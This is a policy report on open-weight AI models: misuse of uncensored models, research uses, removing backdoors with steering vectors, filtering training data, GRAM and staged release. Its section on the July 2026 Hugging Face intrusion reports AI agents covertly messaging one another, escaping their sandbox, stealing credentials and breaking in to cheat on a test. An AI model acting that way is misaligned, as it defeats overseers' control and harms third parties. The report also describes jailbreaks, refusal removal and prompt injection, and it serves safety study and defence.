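Download totals can mislead. Lin and colleagues report an average that implies about 179 million downloads in total. But seven of their ten most popular models, accounting for about 40% of that total, were general releases from Mistral and EleutherAI, which people download for many reasons. Only about 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads. Hugging Face also counts downloads rather than people, and a company's automated systems may download the same model many times.

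Altered models still refuse some harmful requests. Lin and colleagues tested a sample of 84 altered models from their list on 55 such requests. The models complied with 69% on average, compared with 23% for 22 models that still had safeguards. Sokhansanj found in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that altered models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as those with 70 billion. The smaller models' answers may still be less useful.

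10a Labs also looked for programs built on these models and found 1,643 on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It classified 411 of them (25%) as openly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. Many people probably have ordinary reasons for wanting a model that refuses less, such as writing fiction or testing their own company's security.

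The count of malicious programs is uncertain because a language model sorted the entries and nobody checked a sample by hand. A published program may also never have been used in a crime. GitHub users give "stars" to projects they like, and the 1,643 programs had about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each, so most of them probably have few users. The study shows that people can easily find a small model without safeguards, but it doesn't show how often they use such models to hurt others.

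### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

The absence of a catastrophe is still some evidence about how dangerous small open models are. People attempt fraud and hacking every day, and they have had these models for years. If the models had made ordinary criminals several times more effective, companies and police would probably have noticed a sharp rise in losses, even without knowing which model was responsible. The lack of an obvious jump is moderate evidence that the older small models didn't transform cybercrime.

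Terrorism is different because attempts at mass murder with biological or chemical weapons are rare. If the normal chance of a successful attack is 2% a year and open models double it to 4%, the chance of a year without an attack falls only from 98% to 96%. Someone who began the year 50% confident that the models had doubled the danger, and otherwise thought they had no effect, would still be 49.5% confident after a year without an attack. Such a year is therefore very weak evidence against a doubling, which could mean thousands of extra deaths on average. It is better evidence against extreme claims. If open models had raised the rate a hundredfold, to an average of two attacks a year, the chance of a year without one would be only about 14%.

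The most capable open models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, are also only a few months old, and planning an attack can take much longer. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had worked on chemical and biological weapons for several years before that attack. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse, but they warned against treating this as proof of safety because capabilities were advancing so quickly. The models they were writing about were much weaker than today's, so their good record is weak evidence that newer models are safe.

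An open model might also have contributed to an attack without anyone knowing. After a man blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police said he had used ChatGPT to look up information about explosives. If he had used a model running on his own computer, the evidence would exist only there. Many computers could hold such evidence. *Silent Brothers*, a SentinelOne study of computers running a popular program for open models, found 40,694 with models from both the Llama and Qwen2 families.

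No one is measuring the problem thoroughly, either. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, points out that the American government's testing agreements with the major laboratories cover cyber, biological and chemical threats. There appear to be no plans to test systematically how leading models respond to requests for help with terrorism in general. Most terrorists use guns, vehicles or simple explosives, so their requests could fall outside the agreements.

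*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026, treats the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack as still to come. It makes nine predictions about how a cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind may happen, and describes two hypothetical scenarios. Casper and colleagues worded the predictions so that events could prove them wrong, which should make it harder for people on either side to conclude after an attack that they had expected it all along.

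Distributors are one of the groups whose mistakes the paper examines. They matter especially for open models because a site that hosts the weights may be the last organisation able to stop a dangerous version before people copy it. 10a Labs found accounts repackaging thousands of altered models. These accounts already do much of the distribution, and no developer controls them.

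## What research and defence gain from open weights

Refusal ablation, which removes a model's refusals without further training, closely resembles a method that safety researchers use to study and repair models. Both methods require access to the weights. Most published language research with open models uses small ones. The benefits for computer security are harder to judge. In the best-known case, Hugging Face used a large open model to investigate a break-in.

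### What people can do with the weights

A researcher using a company's interface usually sends text and gets text back. Someone with the weights can also:

- read the numbers inside the model as it works, and change them to see what happens;
- retrain the model on any data, including data meant to make it misbehave;
- keep an exact copy and repeat an experiment years later;
- work on confidential records without sending them to another company.

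Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, but the companies decide which models and data to allow. This may be one reason scientists adapt open models more often. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* that scientists customised the model in 40% of cases when it was open and in 18% when it was closed.

Exact copies matter because companies retire closed models quickly. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, checked 74,029 language-research papers published since 2018. Of these, 20,575 used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and about a third of those relied on at least one model that its developer had shut down by June 2026. In 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from these companies had been shut down, so nobody could rerun that part of the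 work through an official interface. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave the exact version. Dong and colleagues also cite a team that examined 85 studies that used OpenAI models and could not fully reproduce any.

With open weights, other researchers can rerun an experiment as long as someone has kept the weights and recorded the settings. But they can't check how the developer made the model if its training data is secret.

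The study by Dong and colleagues itself shows how small models can help research. They used Gemma4-31B-it, an open Google model, to read all 74,029 papers and list the models in each. The lists were 94.6% accurate in a hand check of 100 papers. When the team repeated the work with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the results agreed 96.7% of the time.

### Removing a backdoor, step by step

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. For example, a programming assistant might write unsafe code only for people who mention a particular company. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, because the testers wouldn't know to mention that company.

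In 2025, Narmeen Oozeer's team tested whether researchers could disable a backdoor in a very small model and then use the same cure on larger ones. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, summarise the results, though Oozeer is one of their co-authors, so this is not an independent account. The experiment had four main steps:

1. **Plant the backdoor.** The team worked with a version of Alibaba's Qwen that had 0.5 billion parameters and a planted backdoor. Researchers normally plant one by fine-tuning a model on examples that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour.
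2. **Find the pattern.** For every token, each layer of a model produces a list of numbers. Researchers can compare the lists from text with the trigger and text without it. The difference gives them a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's internal activity that goes with the behaviour.
3. **Change the activity.** While the model is running, they add a multiple of the vector to the layer's numbers:

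   new activity = old activity + strength × steering vector

With the steering vector at the right strength, which can be negative, the trigger almost never worked. The team trained a small network to translate activity in the first model into activity in a larger one, then used it to convert the steering vector. The trigger had worked nearly every time in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. With the converted vector, it worked less than 5% of the time. Vectors made directly for the larger models did at most two percentage points better.

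Every step required access to the weights. The researchers had to retrain a model, record its internal activity and alter that activity while it ran, and the last step required matching records from two models. Upadhyay and colleagues put the computing cost at under $80, so a student could afford to repeat the work.

Because the team knew that the backdoor existed, the experiment is better evidence that researchers can transfer a fix between models than that they can discover an unknown problem. The method also worked, with somewhat larger losses, for six other behaviours, including refusal and flattery. Someone could use a refusal vector to make a model refuse more reliably or to stop it refusing at all.

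### Which models researchers use

Ryan Greenblatt's post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argued that open weights help outside researchers enough to justify some serious risks. In 2025, a commenter challenged the idea that safety research needs very large open models. The commenter could find little sign that safety researchers had used the full weights of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which have 671 billion parameters. Researchers had instead used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter QwQ, according to the commenter. If that is right, developers could keep the largest models closed with little loss to safety research. Another reply was that people did use Llama 70B and would probably move on to somewhat bigger models.

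Both comments fit the figures from Dong and colleagues. Among the language-research papers, 20,191 used at least one open model of known size, and the median size was 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Papers | Share of the 20,191 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 12,198 | 60% |
| 8 billion | 8,826 | 44% |
| 13 billion | 3,694 | 18% |
| 32 billion | 2,109 | 10% |
| 70 billion | 4,605 | 23% |
| 72 billion | 1,968 | 10% |

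The shares add up to more than 100% because most papers used several models. None of the ten most common sizes was above 72 billion parameters. The count may miss some very large models, because the researchers took sizes from model names where they could, and a name like DeepSeek-R1 doesn't include one. It also covers language research in general, not just safety. But recent interpretability work looks similar. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on a single 48 GB card.

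Researchers may use small models because those are all they can afford. In Dong and colleagues' data, a few institutions account for a larger share of the work on models above 70 billion parameters than of the work on small models. Richer countries also use open language models more. In each year studied, a share of open-model use 10 percentage points higher was associated with 20 to 33% higher GDP per person. This doesn't show that either causes the other, but it weakens the claim that open weights put poor and rich researchers on the same footing. Someone without suitable hardware may find it easier to pay a company for each request than to run an open model.

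Closed models remain common too. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for language models that the authors had used. Articles that used only one family of models are the most informative, because their authors had to choose. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of these articles used an open family, almost the same share as used OpenAI's GPT models. GPT's share had been 80.9% in 2023.

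Qwen accounted for half of the open-model choices, and Chinese models together for about 60%. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open model, after allowing for date and field. Dunivin concludes that many scientists want a good, affordable model that handles their language, and that the Chinese models that meet those needs happen to be open. Their choices therefore don't simply reflect support for open science. American restrictions on Chinese models would affect a large share of the open models that scientists now use.

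### Whether findings on small models carry over

If researchers mostly study small models, the value of their work for safety depends on whether it also applies to frontier models. Results sometimes carry over to larger models, at least over a modest range of sizes. Oozeer's cure worked on a model six times the size of the original. In another experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, steering vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters worked about as well in an 8-billion-parameter model as vectors made for that model.

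Some weaknesses also look similar in models of different sizes. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested attacks that hide instructions in official notices to pilots that a model has to read. Across seven open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, the attacks worked between 52.9% and 63.9% of the time, with no clear trend by size. Testing only the smallest model would have given a researcher a fair idea of the result for the largest. The test had no matched control, and some models could write longer answers than others, so the exact percentages matter less than the lack of a trend.

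The smallest Qwen model in Far.ai's tests refused much less than the larger ones, so a researcher who studied only that model would have had very few refusals to examine.

The location of a mechanism in one model may also be a poor guide to its location in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied the parts of language models that attend to the previous token. The models had between 14 and 410 million parameters, and each was trained from several random starting points. These parts developed in a similar way in all the models, though earlier and more strongly in the larger ones, but their positions in the network were much less consistent. The study needed copies of the weights from different stages of training, which most open-weight developers don't publish.

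All of these steering experiments used models much smaller than those at the frontier. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter model. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) lists several reasons why methods may fail on models with more than about 70 billion parameters. The parts of a large model can interact in far more ways, and each word it writes may depend on so many of them that researchers struggle to isolate a cause.

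Researchers also disagree about how model size affects superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Upadhyay and colleagues expect concepts to overlap less in larger models, which would make them easier to separate. *Not All Attention Is Equal* describes the opposite hypothesis, that superposition gets worse with size. Upadhyay and colleagues support their view with experiments on toy models, so the question is still open for the largest models.

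One proposal to keep small models relevant to frontier research would require every company that releases a frontier model to also publish a small one distilled from it, using the same data and a similar design. The small model would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter version would cost an estimated $93,000 or so. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that frontier models differ so much in data and design that each may need its own analysis, and a matching small model would address that problem. But someone would still have to check the results on the large model.

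Small models are therefore enough for inventing and testing many methods, but not for showing that a method works on the most capable systems. Outside researchers could run that check on a large open model, or a company could give them access to a closed model's internals. Greenblatt accepts that better access of this kind would make open weights substantially less valuable for safety.

### Gains in other sciences

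One of the clearest results from a small model is in cell biology. In October 2025, Google and Yale University announced C2S-Scale, a 27-billion-parameter model built by further training Google's open Gemma model on data about individual cells. They used it to predict how more than 4,000 drugs would affect the immune system's ability to recognise tumour cells. The model picked out silmitasertib, a drug that researchers had not linked to this effect. In laboratory tests, silmitasertib combined with a low dose of interferon made human cells display about 50% more of the protein fragments that immune cells look for. This gives cancer researchers a new idea to pursue, but it doesn't show that the drug would help patients.

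Most models used across science as a whole are much smaller than that. Trišović and colleagues examined research use of foundation models, which are pretrained models that can be adapted to many tasks, up to 2024. They estimate that about 81,000 papers used or customised one in 2023 alone. Open models made up 78% of those that scientists had adopted since 2019. That share is much higher than Dunivin's because it includes image-analysis models, which were the most common type. Even in 2024, nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted had fewer than a billion parameters. Much of the scientific benefit of openness therefore comes from small, specialised models that a rule aimed at capable chatbots need not cover.

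Trišović and colleagues suspect that scientists are missing out by using such small models. Papers that used a model ten times larger appeared, on average, in journals with an impact factor 0.9 higher and received about 1.2 times as many citations. The comparison accounts for year and field but may not account for funding. A well-funded laboratory can afford larger models and may also do more influential work for other reasons.

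### Estimates of economic value

There is no good estimate of what open-weight models add to the economy. Özcan and colleagues found few direct studies, so they looked at related figures. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that open science was worth €65 to 95 billion a year to the EU. A 2024 study put the long-run contribution of open-source software at about 2.2% of GDP. On GitHub, the number of public generative AI projects nearly doubled in 2024, to almost 150,000.

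These figures show that sharing knowledge can be very valuable, but they are weak evidence about the value of open model weights. Open science includes publications and data, and open-source software is built into products that people have relied on for decades. The GitHub figure counts projects, many of which may have no users.

An estimate should also compare open release with the most likely alternative. If a company would otherwise have sold access to the same model, the gain from publishing it is only the extra value from lower prices, privacy, customisation and freedom from one supplier. That could be nearly the whole benefit for a clinic that can't legally send its records elsewhere, but it may be close to zero for a person asking for a recipe.

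Greenblatt's post suggests how large the gain from opening a dangerous model would have to be to outweigh the harm. He guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause an average of 100,000 deaths a year. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset this, open release would have to raise GDP by roughly 0.1 to 1% more than closed release of the same models, and he doubted that it would. The 2.2% figure for open-source software is well above that range, but it measures a total contribution and concerns a different technology. Most small models don't need gains this large to justify open release, because nobody has shown that they cause harm on that scale.

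### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began when OpenAI tested its own models on ExploitGym, which requires AI agents to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability (OpenAI, 2026). An internal research prototype did most of the work in the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sold to the public, did the rest. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could get software packages through an internal service.

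There had been warnings. According to the technical report that OpenAI published later, agents had been using the package service since May to leave messages for one another. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July agents overloaded the service and took it offline. After finding that the agents had taken control of the service, OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

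| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–9 | Agents used another unknown flaw in the package service to reach the internet |
| 10 | An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents |
| 11 | Agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's systems reveal secrets, then began running commands on its machines |
| 12 | Agents gained administrator powers over several groups of machines |
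| 13 | Agents changed a private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. The recorded activity ended that afternoon |
| 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 20 | OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests |
| 21 | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible |

The agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, having worked out that it might hold the answers. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later timeline in which the company said it had recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The only customer content they had opened was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests.

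Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that used language models to sort through security alerts. Staff then gave records of the attack to commercial frontier models to reconstruct what the attacker had done, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The records were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

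The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They used it to decode most of the hidden commands, work out which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from false trails. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also meant the staff didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company.

Some of the evidence was still too confusing to trust. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident, explained on the website of the training organisation SANS that harmless test code looked just like real malware. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

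### What the intrusion does and doesn't prove

The incident shows that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders when they most need help. It also shows why a company might want a capable model that nobody else can switch off. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would not have had GLM-5.2. Sherman accepts that such models could contain backdoors, so a company should test one before relying on it.

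But GLM-5.2 did not stop the attack by itself. Forlini reported in July that Hugging Face had used it to detect the intrusion, while Hugging Face says that a separate monitoring system did so and that it used GLM-5.2 to investigate afterwards. The company hasn't said which models sort its alerts.

The case also doesn't show that a small model would have been good enough. One reader of the disclosure asked whether Qwen 3.6 27B, which fits on a gaming graphics card, could analyse such an attack usefully. Another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four compact AI computers. That helps a medium-sized company but doesn't answer the question. A small model could probably sort and summarise logs. Following a chain of thousands of disguised actions is harder, and repeating the analysis with smaller models would help show where they fail.

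Trusted access to closed models could also have solved the problem. Under such a scheme, a company verifies a security team's identity and then relaxes the safeguards for it. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its scheme after the attack and encouraged other defenders to apply. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that no frontier provider offered incident responders a verified way past the safeguards. That may be too sweeping, but Hugging Face clearly had no scheme it could use that weekend.

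A company can apply for an exception in advance, so this is partly a matter of preparation. Lee argues that an exception process is still a poor backup and that security teams should test an open model before they need it. He has a point, because a provider might be slow to approve a request, and some victims can't send stolen credentials to an outside company. Large organisations should probably arrange both an exception and an open model.

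### Whether open weights favour attackers or defenders

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that open models can help a skilled defender, but Epoch AI's Firefox attacks with GLM-5.3 are good evidence that they can also help attackers. In July the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack in the real world, according to Forlini. A later version targeted companies' trained AI models. The report doesn't establish that the attackers used an open model, so it is better evidence of what automated attackers can do than of the effect of open weights.

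Closed models can make attackers' work harder. *AISN 47* reports Google's finding that Iranian, Chinese and North Korean hackers mostly used its Gemini model as a research assistant. They tried publicly available jailbreaks, which failed, and Google closed accounts linked to misuse.

Defenders gain most when they get a capable model before attackers do, as Mozilla did with Claude Mythos Preview. Publishing weights helps the many defenders who aren't on a company's list of trusted users, but it helps attackers on the same day. Restricting access at first and publishing the weights later, as with GLM-5.3, can help both groups of defenders.

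Small models probably help defenders more than attackers at the moment, because they are better at diagnosing software flaws than at exploiting them. A programmer can use a correct diagnosis to repair the software, while an attacker still has to turn it into a working exploit.

This advantage is limited because defenders have to spend time on false alarms and repair every serious flaw, while attackers need only one they can exploit. Small models are also improving, and the advantage will shrink as they get better at building attacks.

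In biology, attackers have the advantage because, as Amodei says, vaccines take far longer to produce than software repairs. Even a supporter of open source worries, in the forum post *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, that human bodies will remain vulnerable even if people manage to protect infrastructure. Wide access to a model with dangerous biological ability would therefore be hard to justify on defensive grounds, even if such access had worked well for computer security.

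## Whether a model can be made safer before its weights are published

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing its weights would let a developer avoid much of the conflict between helping defenders and helping attackers. Researchers have partly managed this for biology, in models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Their method withstands far more tampering than trained refusals do, but users can still give the model the missing text. Nobody has shown that the method works for hacking. A developer can also change how it releases a model, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026.

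### Why the safeguard has to be in the weights or the release

Developers of open-weight models can publish filters like those that protect closed models, as Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have done. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that anyone running a model privately can leave the filters off. To hinder deliberate misuse, a developer has to build the safeguard into the weights or control who gets the model and when.

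Refusal training changes a model's weights, but it affects whether the model answers and removes almost none of its knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the group's own research, proposes intervening earlier, by keeping dangerous subjects out of the training data. A model that never learned a subject can't help much with it, even after all its refusals have been removed.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

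O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Some learned from ordinary text, and others from the same text without documents related to biological threats. The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms that a language model had picked out of 24,453 specialist biology documents. About 92% of the main training documents contained too few of these terms to need checking and went straight through.
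2. A small classifier read the rest and separated the worrying documents from ordinary biology.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search had caught, which was 8.4% of the main training documents. The two-stage version used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers measured the effect with the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark that Far.ai also used. The unfiltered model scored just over 50%, a weak result given that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore made two harder versions of the test. The first dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On it, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, but another safeguard, circuit breaking, lowered scores further. The second version had the model rate each answer separately, without seeing the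 alternatives, and there the filtered models did no better than guessing.

The filtered models lost nothing measurable on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. This took about 10,000 steps, each an adjustment of the weights after the model has read a batch of examples. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best of those methods. Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a model's refusals by accident, but fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless encyclopaedia articles didn't raise their biology scores at all.

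O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't a lot. The retraining took 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and someone who can do a hundred steps can probably do thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training text. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. This obstacle would probably stop a lone amateur more often than a government or a well-funded group.

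The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use information it never learned if someone supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, but no defence worked when the researchers combined retraining with supplied text.

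O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. This is reassuring if the person only needs a fact. But a novice may not know which paper to look for or may not understand it, and a model that can explain difficult text would still help them.

### Whether filtering works in larger models

The models in that study were weak even for their size. They were trained on 550 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of what Z.ai used to train GLM-5. In Far.ai's tests, ordinary models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 73 to 75% on the same biology questions. A stronger model might recover the missing knowledge from less text, or might infer some of it from documents the filter classified as harmless.

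A filter of the same accuracy also misses more dangerous text when the training set is larger. Suppose one token in 10,000 comes from a dangerous document and the filter misses 1% of those tokens. About 550,000 dangerous tokens would remain in a training set of 550 billion, and 28.5 million would remain in one the size of GLM-5's, which has 28.5 trillion.

Results from the large companies are mixed. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. On a test of harmful knowledge, this reduced the model's lead over random guessing by a third, and the model kept its useful abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, according to OpenAI's own worst-case study. Developers seldom publish how much they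 removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter worked better than another.

The closest thing to a larger follow-up is *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which compared filtered and unfiltered models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones on virology, and retraining closed less of the gap. That is encouraging, but the largest of these models was smaller than the ones O'Brien's team used. Larger filtered models also still knew more about the removed subjects than smaller ones did. Danger depends on how much a model knows, rather than how far it trails an unfiltered one, so a filter that makes a 5-billion-parameter model safe might not be enough for a 30-billion-parameter one. Nobody appears to have published a similar controlled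 test at that size.

### Do users of small models give up much?

One argument for filtering small models first is that their users would hardly notice. Most people who run a model at home want help with writing, programming or office work, and never ask about dangerous viruses. A virologist who needs that knowledge can use a larger model or apply for special access to a closed one. Small models also have limited room for facts, so a developer might as well use the space for something else.

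The argument is probably right for general users. The tests outside biology showed no loss, and filtering requires only a modest amount of extra computing. The computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computing needed for training also rises with the number of active parameters, so filtering adds proportionally more for a small model. Applying O'Brien's filter to a model with 3 billion active parameters would take about 2% as much computing as training it, which would still be practical for a developer.

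Biologists and doctors, who have some of the best reasons to run a small model privately, could lose more from filtering, because a strict keyword filter can remove a lot of legitimate medicine from the training data along with the dangerous material. The cell-biology model that suggested a new use for silmitasertib began as a general 27-billion-parameter model, and it isn't known whether a filtered version would have done as well. A developer could publish a filtered model for everyone and give hospitals and laboratories a fuller version under contract, but the people who most need the biology would then lose some of the freedom that open weights give them.

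The safety gain from filtering may also be smaller than it looks. Small models hold few rare facts anyway, so an attacker would rely mostly on their ability to read and explain documents he supplies, and filtering leaves that ability intact. Distillation could also restore some of the missing knowledge if the larger model used to train the small one wasn't filtered and its answers cover the same subjects.

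The argument is much weaker for hacking. Many people use small models to write and repair code, and a model that can recognise a security flaw can help to fix or exploit it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability came largely from training in which Z.ai rewarded it for solving security tasks in simulated environments, and that it became better at building attacks than the company had intended. Removing books and articles about hacking from the original training data would not have prevented that.

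Filtering also offers little protection against sexual abuse imagery. Developers should keep such images out of their training data, but offenders fine-tune open image models on their own collections, so they don't face the shortage of training material that might hold back a biological attacker.

Filtering small models therefore makes most sense for biological weapons, where the possible harm is greatest and few users need the dangerous details.

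### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have also tried to make finished models harder to alter. Circuit breaking trains a model to keep its internal activity the same on harmless text, but pushes that activity in an unrelated direction on harmful text so that the model can't use its harmful knowledge. In another approach, the developer simulates someone retraining the model to do harm, adjusts the weights so that the same retraining would achieve less, and repeats this many times.

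These methods have a poor record. Their inventors often report that a model withstood training on thousands of harmful examples, but other researchers can usually undo the methods within several hundred training steps. Models that withstand more training tend to lose general knowledge or write less fluently. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking initially worked as well as filtering the training data, but even fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid it.

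This is probably because safety training added later leaves the knowledge in the model. It mostly teaches the model not to use that knowledge, and a little more training can undo this. A model trained on filtered data has to learn the subject from the beginning.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, in the hope that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This didn't work, and the false documents often raised the models' scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best results across the attacks they tried. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be worth adding to a filtered model, but a developer shouldn't rely on it alone.

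### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces one model with one set of knowledge, so a developer that also wants a version for vetted virologists has to train another. The research company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, has developed a method called GRAM that produces both versions in one training run.

GRAM adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject, such as virology. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next token. Training always updates the module but often leaves the general weights unchanged, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. Afterwards, the developer can delete the module and publish the rest of the model.

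The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and general performance hardly changed. With four modules, the developer can choose among 16 versions of the model without further training. GRAM also worked better than filtering when the researchers removed the subject labels from half the training data. This would help real developers, because nobody can label trillions of tokens correctly.

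Amodei mentioned this research in July as a promising way to make open models safer. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate, and the company has not used GRAM in any of its products.

The tampering test was also mild. The researchers retrained the models on about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien's team used, and expect an attacker with more text to recover part of the knowledge. They judged success by how well a model predicts text, which doesn't show whether the model could help someone with a real task.

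Their scores also show that deleting a module doesn't remove everything. In an early experiment with children's stories, a model without the module for one type of story still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did after 61% of its training. Filtering gave a similar figure, 65%. This was a hard case because children's stories share a lot of language, but text about viruses also shares a lot with other text about biology.

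Another problem is that future models may be able to work out what the developer removed, as the title of the forum post *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* suggests. Small models are probably less able to do this than large ones, which would be a reason to try the method on small models first.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Developers can also reduce risk by delaying a release. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks. During that time, selected security partners used the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened the safeguards. In *GLM-5.3*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that Z.ai wrote in the model card that the model's cyber abilities had developed faster than the company expected. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over the model once the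 weights were public.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. The licence allows commercial use and fine-tuning, but organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue need a security review before they can sell access to the model, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). That rule covers a few very large companies, which are unlikely to plan attacks.

Z.ai doesn't appear to have published the results of its two-week evaluation, so outsiders can't tell what it found or changed. Later tests suggest the safeguards were still weak. Anthropic's researchers got past them with simple techniques in most of their trials, though Anthropic competes with Z.ai. The security firm Irregular, which doesn't sell models, found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, AsiaOne reported. Fasano and colleagues noted that the US government's assessment appeared on 17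 September, 20 days after the weights were published.

The delay may still have helped, because Z.ai's partners could look for flaws in their own software before everyone else had the model. But two weeks is only long enough for organisations that can fix flaws quickly. Testing before release is most valuable if a bad result can stop the release, and Z.ai doesn't seem to have said what result would have made it withhold the weights.

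Z.ai doesn't seem to have announced a security delay for its medium model, GLM-5.3 Flash, like the one for its larger model. It first let people try Flash anonymously under the name Ox Alpha, which gave it a chance to see how they used the model. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that Z.ai had identified the model and published its weights by 27 August. The larger model's weights came out on 28 August. Flash is easier to run, so the security tests would have been at least as useful for it.

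### Other ways to release a model

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was much slower, taking nine months. The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights, but GLM-5.2 was released before it was tested. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, and CAISI published its assessment on 8 July, when people had been able to copy the weights for three weeks.

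Many developers have reported even less. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examines the documentation for the ten most-downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025:

| Safeguard | Families whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data with safety in mind | 6 of 10 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
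| Testing what the model can do after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace copies and modified versions | 0 of 10 |

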